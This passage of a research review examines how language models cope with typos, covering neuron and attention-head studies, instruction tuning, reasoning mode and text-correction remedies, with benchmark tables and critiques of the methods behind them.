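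Researchers disagree about how much spelling information the embedding contains. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear probe, the simple kind that Acharya and colleagues used, couldn't extract letters from embeddings. The results may differ because Acharya and colleagues tested their probe on new words but not on new tokens. If "jumping" was in the training set and "walking" was in the test set, the probe could identify the last letter by recognizing the shared final token "ing", even if the embedding contained no spelling information. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

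*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that building spelling into the embeddings during training improved models of several sizes on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling. This suggests that ordinary training leaves out useful spelling knowledge at all of those sizes, but the experiment didn't measure tolerance of typos.

### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

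In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues looked for neurons and attention heads that specialise in typos. Neurons are the individual units of a model's feed-forward networks, and attention heads are the units within each layer that carry out attention in parallel. The researchers used the dictionary task in which a model reads "a young swan" and has to answer "cygnet".

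They ran each definition in three versions. In the clean version, "young" was one token. In the typo version, "youneg" became "you" and "neg". In the split version, the spelling was correct but the researchers cut the word into the same number of pieces, "y" and "oung". They then gave every neuron a score:

typo score = activation on typo text − the larger of (activation on clean text, activation on split text)

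Subtracting the split version excludes neurons that respond to any broken word. The researchers called the top 0.5 percent "typo neurons". Many of these were in the first fifth of the layers in Gemma 2 and in the last fifth in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. All ten models also had many in the middle layers, and according to the paper, these use the wider context to work out the word.

A neuron might score high because it repairs typos or because typos disrupt it, and Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell which. When the two larger Gemma models answered wrongly, more of their typo neurons were in the early layers than when they answered correctly.

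They therefore switched the neurons off. The table gives each model's accuracy on definitions it had answered correctly without typos, so every model starts at 100 percent. The misspelled definitions have one typo each.

| Model | Clean, typo neurons off (%) | Misspelled, nothing off (%) | Misspelled, typo neurons off (%) | Misspelled, random neurons off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 84 | 86 | 73 | 87 |
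| Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 93 | 90 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96 | 95 | 91 | 94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73 | 69 | 46 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87 | 90 | 79 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 94 | 80 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84 | 92 | 71 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 92 | 80 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92 | 95 | 82 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93 | 96 | 85 | 96 |

Switching off typo neurons did more harm than switching off random ones, so these neurons matter. But in seven of the ten models, scores fell at least as much on clean definitions as on misspelled ones. The other three, all Qwen2.5 models, lost 4 or 5 points more on misspelled definitions. The name "typo neurons" is therefore too narrow, since they seem to do general work on words, as the paper partly acknowledges.

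In the column with nothing switched off, tolerance grows with model size, mostly among the smaller models. Llama gains 21 points between 1 and 3 billion parameters and only 4 more by 8 billion. The larger models stay ahead with up to 16 typos per definition.

Turning off the typo neurons also hurt the larger models less. On misspelled text, the loss fell from 13 points in the smallest Gemma model to 4 in the largest, and from 21 to 11 in Qwen2.5. Larger models may spread typo correction over more neurons, or they may just have more spare capacity overall. Their losses on clean text also shrank, which fits the second explanation equally well.

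With 16 typos, many more neurons in most models responded as strongly as the typo neurons had to a single typo, but the number didn't rise in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 32B. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the neurons in larger models can handle any number of typos, but they didn't test whether this pattern affects accuracy.

The results for attention heads are weaker. The researchers picked the 1.5 percent of heads whose attention changed most in response to typos. Most of these "typo heads" spread their attention more widely when a typo was present. Switching them off in Gemma 2 27B cut accuracy on misspelled text from 95 to 67 percent, but switching off the same number of random heads cut it to 33 percent. In all three Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, either choice left accuracy below 20 percent, so the comparison is uninformative about typos. The paper's conclusion that typo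 heads matter more in small models rests mainly on Gemma 2 2B and the two smaller Qwen models.

### Attention to the broken pieces

Zhu and colleagues measured how much of a model's attention went to tokens from misspelled words. With letter swaps in 10 percent of the words, those tokens received 10 percent of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B, 12 percent in Mistral-7B, 19 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 31 percent in Qwen3.5-9B. This was often more than their share of the text. The researchers call this attention diversion because they think these tokens draw attention away from the evidence a model needs.

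The amount of diversion is a poor predictor of lost accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B showed less diversion on GSM8K than on BoolQ but lost far more accuracy on GSM8K. Among swapped GSM8K problems, diversion didn't predict which answers would become wrong once the researchers accounted for swaps that affected a number.

Fragmentation predicts errors better, but the amount of fragmentation doesn't fully determine them either. Across four tests, answers were more likely to become wrong when typos had introduced more new tokens, even after allowing for prompt length. But simulated scanning errors in 20 percent of words fragmented GSM8K problems about three times as much as letter swaps in 10 percent of words, and Llama-3.3-70B still handled the scanning errors much better.

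A direct comparison with longer prompts was inconclusive. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2 percent on 500 problems with keyboard noise and 66.2 percent on clean problems padded to the same length with harmless words. The researchers take this as evidence that fragmentation, rather than length, lowers accuracy, but chance could explain a 2-point difference.

When Zhu and colleagues reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attention to unusual tokens, its GSM8K score fell by up to 31 points, so the model needs at least some of the attention it gives to the pieces of misspelled words. Yang and colleagues likewise found that characters must attend to one another before the model can rebuild a word. In another test, Zhu and colleagues replaced about three damaged embeddings per problem with similar ones from the clean text. This raised accuracy from 42 to 52 percent, compared with 80 percent on clean problems.

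They then combined the two approaches on 100 GSM8K problems with letter swaps. They ran each problem in its clean and damaged forms and copied the attention pattern, the token embeddings, or both from the clean run into the damaged one. The attention pattern determines which tokens the model draws information from, and the embeddings determine what that information is. The table shows their results converted to percentage points.

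| Model | Lost to swaps | Change with clean attention | Change with clean content | Change with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

Restoring clean attention alone lowered accuracy in all four models, and only Mistral's drop could easily be chance. Restoring clean content alone clearly helped only Llama. Restoring both recovered 71 percent of the lost accuracy in Llama, 54 percent in Mistral and 45 percent in Gemma. Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos damage attention and content together, so repairing only one is of little use.

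The clean run's attention pattern harms the damaged run because "happy" is a single token in the clean run and doesn't have to be assembled from pieces. The pattern therefore includes little attention from "yp" back to "hap", which the damaged run needs to assemble the word.

The recovery with both restored is less impressive than it sounds, because the model has then been given almost the entire clean problem. Restoring the content also restores any numbers that the swaps changed, which a model could not recover however well it read typos. In Qwen3.5-9B, restoring both left accuracy 7 points lower than restoring nothing. That could be chance, or the copying itself could do some harm, in which case it may have contributed to the losses from clean attention.

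### The missing comparison across sizes

All the models in this experiment have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues did test Llama-3.3-70B, but through an online service that returned only its answers, so they couldn't examine its attention. Tsuji and colleagues switched off parts of models of several sizes, but those parts weren't specific to typos. We therefore still don't know which step of the repair improves as models grow.

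The dense Qwen3 models would be good for testing whether small models fail on typos because they never rebuild the intended word. Their weights are public, and their tolerance of typos varies widely. Researchers could misspell ordinary words, leave the numbers unchanged, and replace the representation at the end of each misspelled word with the one from a run on the correctly spelled text, one layer at a time. If small models never rebuild the word, the replacement should correct many of their answers even in the middle layers. In large models, it should make little difference after the first few layers, because they would already have rebuilt the word.

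## Whether instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning change the trend

Most people use instruction-tuned language models, and many now turn on reasoning mode. Instruction tuning or reasoning could change how well a model handles typos, or how much a larger size helps.

The size trend doesn't depend on tuning. It appeared in the eight GPT-3 models that unscrambled words and in the three *TokSuite* models whose losses from noise shrank between 0.3 and 7 billion parameters, all of which were base models. It is harder to tell whether tuning makes the trend steeper or flatter.

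### Base models and their tuned versions

Zhao and colleagues compared nine pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Tuning raised scores on clean text, but with typos in 10 or 40 percent of the words, the tuned models often lost as many points as their base versions, and sometimes more. On MGSM, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 percent on clean problems to 33 percent when 40 percent of the words had typos. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning improves performance but not robustness, and may even make models more brittle.

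These drops are absolute, which makes the tuned models look worse because they start with higher scores. If a base model and its tuned version lose the same number of points, the tuned version has the smaller relative drop. The paper charts the base models' scores but doesn't report their relative drops, so its results don't establish that tuning makes models more fragile.

The limit on answer length may also have hurt the tuned models. On MGSM, the prompt asked for step-by-step working, but the researchers cut answers off at 200 tokens. A model that restates a garbled question before solving it could reach the limit before giving an answer.

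Zhao and colleagues give relative drops by size only for the tuned models, so their figures can't show whether tuning changes the trend. *LANTERN* gives MMLU results for two Gemma models, both before and after tuning. The larger model had the smaller relative drop before tuning and the bigger drop after it, which would suggest that tuning reversed the trend. But the larger model was also older and, once tuned, weaker on clean text, so its tuning may have been poor.

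### Copying the mistakes

*Broken Tokens?* seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, because it reports that tolerance of oddly split text appears during instruction tuning. The researchers tested OLMo 2 and Llama models at successive stages of tuning by giving them correctly spelled requests split into single characters and scoring the replies.

The base models replied with near-gibberish. At most 32 percent of the words in their replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Much of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example responses.

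Yet the base models could read the text. When asked to repeat an oddly split word, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8 percent of the time before tuning and 92.0 percent after it. Neither version could reliably tell such a word from a real misspelling. The base version scored 48.2 percent and the tuned version 55.8 percent on a test where guessing scores 50. The paper's explanation is that both versions treat the text as full of spelling mistakes. A base model continues in the same style, while a tuned model has learned to write a clean reply to whatever it receives.

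In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model in the usual way, and 79 percent of the words in its replies were common English ones. When they fine-tuned it with nothing to mark where the request ended and the response began, the figure was 7 percent. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels restored most of the benefit. The model apparently has to learn that its reply is separate from the request.

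If tuning mainly changes how a model writes, the two studies are compatible. Zhao and colleagues limited answers on XNLI and MMLU to five tokens, so a base model could add little beyond the answer. Their prompts also included worked examples with clean answers for the model to imitate. *Broken Tokens?* didn't test misspelled text, so it doesn't show that tuning helps a model recover missing letters.

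Instruction tuning doesn't stop all copying of typos, either. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models copied "numbe r" into their programs. This may be because completing someone's code is closer to continuing a text than to answering a message.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of worked examples from none to five. Gemma's and Qwen's scores rose with up to three examples, but the gap between their scores on clean and noisy text hardly changed. More examples didn't help OLMo and sometimes lowered its scores.

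Examples can help a great deal when they show the model how to repair the text. Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B problems with an invisible character after every visible one. It solved 43.4 percent of them without help, 66.0 percent when the prompt told it to remove the meaningless characters, and 78.8 percent when the prompt also included one example of doing so. A model can learn less from an example of typo correction, because typos don't follow a simple rule as these invisible characters do.

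### Reasoning mode on and off

Zhuo and colleagues ran three models on GSM8K with reasoning mode off and then on. Each cell in the table gives the two scores in that order.

| Model | Clean (%) | Four edits in 30% of words (%) | 70% of words shuffled (%) | All words shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94.1 → 95.6 | 48.2 → 61.6 | 51.3 → 61.2 | 40.7 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94.8 → 95.6 | 50.3 → 68.4 | 76.0 → 88.2 | 71.6 → 58.0 |
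| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.3 → 94.4 | 69.0 → 74.8 | 84.2 → 91.1 | 82.6 → 90.4 |

Reasoning mode helped all three models at all four typo rates. With 30 percent of words garbled, it cut the relative drop in score from 49 to 36 percent in the smaller Qwen model, from 47 to 28 percent in the larger one, and from 28 to 21 percent in DeepSeek. With about 1,300 problems, the gains for the Qwen models are far too large to be due to chance. Reasoning mode also brought Qwen3-30B-A3B level with the dense Qwen3-32B, which scored 62.0 percent without reasoning mode.

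The clearest exception is Qwen3-235B-A22B on fully shuffled text, where reasoning mode lowered the score by almost 14 points. The drop is surprisingly sudden, since the model had scored 88.2 percent with 70 percent of the words shuffled. It may have reached the online service's default limit on answer length while trying to decode every word, though DeepSeek, also run online, did not have this problem.

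The larger Qwen model gained more from reasoning on garbled problems than the smaller one. Reasoning widened its lead from 2 to 7 points when 30 percent of words were garbled, and from 9 to 13 points when half were. Reasoning may therefore strengthen the size trend, but two mixture-of-experts models are weak evidence. Zhuo and colleagues also tested the dense Qwen3 models only with reasoning off.

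Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-5.4. With one wrong key in 10 percent of the words, it lost an average of 14.7 points with reasoning mode on and 9.3 with it off, from nearly equal clean scores. They suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. The averages hide large differences between tests:

| Test | Keyboard noise, reasoning off: points lost | Keyboard noise, reasoning on: points lost | Letter swaps, reasoning off: points lost | Letter swaps, reasoning on: points lost |
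|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |

Each test had only 100 questions. Across all 400, the losses with and without reasoning would have to differ by about 5.4 points to rule out chance, and under keyboard noise they differ by about that much. Most of that difference comes from HellaSwag. If HellaSwag is excluded, the average loss from keyboard noise is 12.0 points with reasoning and 10.3 without it. On PIQA, reasoning made the model more tolerant of both kinds of typo.

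The same paper has evidence that reasoning can help. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, to answer either directly or step by step. On BoolQ, PIQA and HellaSwag, keyboard noise lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7 points with direct answers and 5.7 points with step-by-step ones. Swaps lowered it by 3.0 and 0.3 points, respectively. On GSM8K, swaps lowered accuracy by 20 points with step-by-step answers and only 2 points with direct ones, but the model solved just 42 percent of the clean problems when answering directly. With swaps, it still solved 70 percent step by step, compared with 40 percent directly. These samples are small too, and chance could explain the differences on the first three tests.

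Romanou and colleagues ran by far the largest test of step-by-step prompting, with 83,870 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. Typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by 2.79 points when the model answered directly and by 2.38 when it reasoned first. Reasoning first reduced the loss by about 15 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

Romanou and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to rate the written reasoning out of 100. Noise lowered the ratings by about 2 points, and correct answers tended to come with better-rated reasoning. They infer that reasoning protects a model mainly when the noise hasn't damaged the reasoning itself. But GPT-5 had the correct answer while rating, so it could have marked down reasoning that led to a different one. That would create some of the link between correct answers and higher ratings.

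### What could reconcile the results

Sample size explains some of the conflict. Zhuo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both compared reasoning modes on only one shared test, GSM8K. On about 1,300 problems, reasoning raised the Qwen models' scores on garbled text by 13 and 18 points. On 100 problems, it increased GPT-5.4's losses by 5 and 8 points. Chance could explain either of the GPT-5.4 differences but not the Qwen gains, so the evidence for mathematics favours reasoning.

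The amount of noise also matters. Zhuo and colleagues' typos lowered the Qwen models' scores by more than 40 points with reasoning off, so reasoning could recover a lot. Keyboard noise lowered GPT-5.4's GSM8K score by only 4 points, so reasoning could recover little and could also lower the score further.

Their typos also don't alter numbers written in digits, while Zhu and colleagues' swaps probably changed some so that the original couldn't be recovered. That would explain why reasoning didn't help with swaps, but not why it made the losses larger. One untested explanation is that GPT-5.4's training data included some of these problems, since GSM8K has been public since 2021. The model might then repeat a memorized solution when it answers directly, but use the altered number when it reasons step by step. Checking whether the wrong answers are correct for the altered problems would settle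 this.

HellaSwag's 17-point gap under keyboard noise probably needs an explanation other than chance. The task is to choose which of four endings best continues a short passage, which depends more on judging plausibility than on working through steps. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found a similar divide on clean questions. On tasks that benefit from step-by-step work, reasoning models reached the right answer after a detected error two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, which the paper classes as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often. This fits the Qwen gains in mathematics and GPT-5.4's losses on HellaSwag, but not GPT-5.4's better results on PIQA.

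The models may also differ, since "reasoning mode" covers several training methods. Reasoning doesn't reliably help even on tasks about letters. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested two newer open models on character-manipulation tasks. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes, while Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with or without it on most of the tasks.

A fairer comparison would test an open model with and without step-by-step reasoning on all of GSM8K and a thousand HellaSwag questions, with one typo in each of 10 percent of the words and all numbers unchanged. Repeating the test on dense Qwen3 models of several sizes would also show whether reasoning changes how typo tolerance varies with model size.

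### Rewriting the question before solving it

Even with reasoning mode off, a chat model usually writes out its working on a mathematics problem, and it often begins by restating a garbled question in clean English. Zhuo and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-30B-A3B restated the question correctly. They then ran the problems again, once telling the model to rewrite the question and once telling it not to.

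| Noise | Answers with a correct rewrite (%) | Share of those solved (%) | Accuracy when told to rewrite (%) | Accuracy when told not to (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of words shuffled | 86 | 81 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 76 | 76 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| 70% shuffled | 68 | 66 | 51.8 | 43.1 |
| 100% shuffled | 48 | 63 | 34.5 | 35.0 |
| Four edits in 30% of words | 67 | 70 | 48.7 | 47.6 |
| Four edits in 50% | 48 | 56 | 25.3 | 28.1 |
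| Four edits in 70% | 29 | 35 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| Four edits in 100% | 16 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

Rewriting raises scores by 7 to 9 points when up to 70 percent of the words are shuffled. The 1-point gain with the mildest typos is not a clear difference, although the paper counts it as an improvement. When typos affect 70 percent of the words, rewriting lowers scores.

A likely reason is that a rewrite turns guesses into plain text. The model can then solve a clean problem if the guesses are right, but if they are wrong, the later steps start from a fluent sentence with no sign of the error. In the paper's illustration of a flawed rewrite, a problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre becomes one about a robot that takes 2 blue balls and half a red one. The answer should be 3, but the model in the illustration rejects 2.5 balls as impossible and settles on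 2.

The second and third columns of the table are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Qwen3-30B-A3B solves 94 percent of clean problems, so it should solve nearly as many after a truly correct rewrite, but it solved only 70 percent of them with the mildest typos. The researchers used the same model to judge the rewrites, and it probably passed some that contained mistakes.

When Zhuo and colleagues examined the model's rewrites of text with invisible characters, they found that it wrote "the" as one token instead of spelling out T, H and E. The model must therefore have recognised the word before rewriting it, rather than using the rewrite to work out the letters. This agrees with the evidence that models rebuild words in their early layers. The rewrite then gives the later steps a clean copy to work from. *Broken Tokens?* suggests that models benefit from similarly clean text when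 they write longer answers.

Rewriting also can't explain most of what reasoning mode adds when the text contains typos. With typos in 30 percent of words, reasoning raised this model's score by 13 points, while rewriting raised it by about 1. With 30 percent of words shuffled, the gains were 10 points and 7 points. Perhaps the longer reasoning lets the model try several readings of a damaged word and keep the one that fits the problem, though the experiments didn't test this.

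### Correcting the text first

The simplest remedy is to correct the spelling before the model answers. Zhu and colleagues tested a spell-checker, a prompt that alerts the model to noise, and a separate step in which the model repairs the text. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 100 questions from each of two tests. The first row shows the points lost to typos, and the others show how each remedy changed the score on noisy text.

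| | BoolQ, keyboard noise | BoolQ, letter swaps | GSM8K, keyboard noise | GSM8K, letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to typos | 10 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Noise-aware prompt | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

The spell-checker's effects are all small enough to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues report that it sometimes changed words with swapped letters into the wrong dictionary word. The noise-aware prompt lowered every score, which suggests that telling a model about typos can't replace giving it a way to fix them.

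Self-repair lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 73 percent to 13 under keyboard noise. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to rewrites that changed facts in the passage. But a model with a useless passage should still get about half of the yes/no questions right by guessing, so many replies probably contained no usable answer, perhaps because the repair step dropped the question or changed the format.

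Repair prompts are prone to this kind of failure. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) prompted ChatGPT to return the corrected instruction with no explanation. For Mistral-7B, the prompt also included a prewritten model reply agreeing to output only the corrected instruction.

In Zhuo and colleagues' experiment, the garbled question stayed in the prompt, so the model could still refer to it. A separate repair step normally replaces the original question, so the model loses any clue that the rewrite leaves out.

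Zhu and colleagues also built a more cautious corrector, which flagged suspicious words and replaced them only with known words of similar spelling. It restored 67 to 70 percent of the damaged words, but it didn't significantly raise accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and test, and it lowered accuracy in one. The researchers argue that a wrong but fluent replacement does more harm than a visible typo, because the typo is at least recognizable as an error.

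*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites a more favourable result from earlier work on classification, where having a model clean up its input over several rounds worked better than combining several outputs or training the model to represent clean and noisy text similarly. The result ranks the three methods but doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy the best one recovered.

A larger model is less likely to lower accuracy when it corrects the text, but it is not clearly better at restoring accuracy lost to noise. When Llama-3.3-70B did the rewriting, accuracy on BoolQ no longer collapsed, and under keyboard noise it rose from 72 to 80 percent, about the same as on clean text. With swaps on BoolQ, its corrections recovered none of the lost accuracy, just as on GSM8K.
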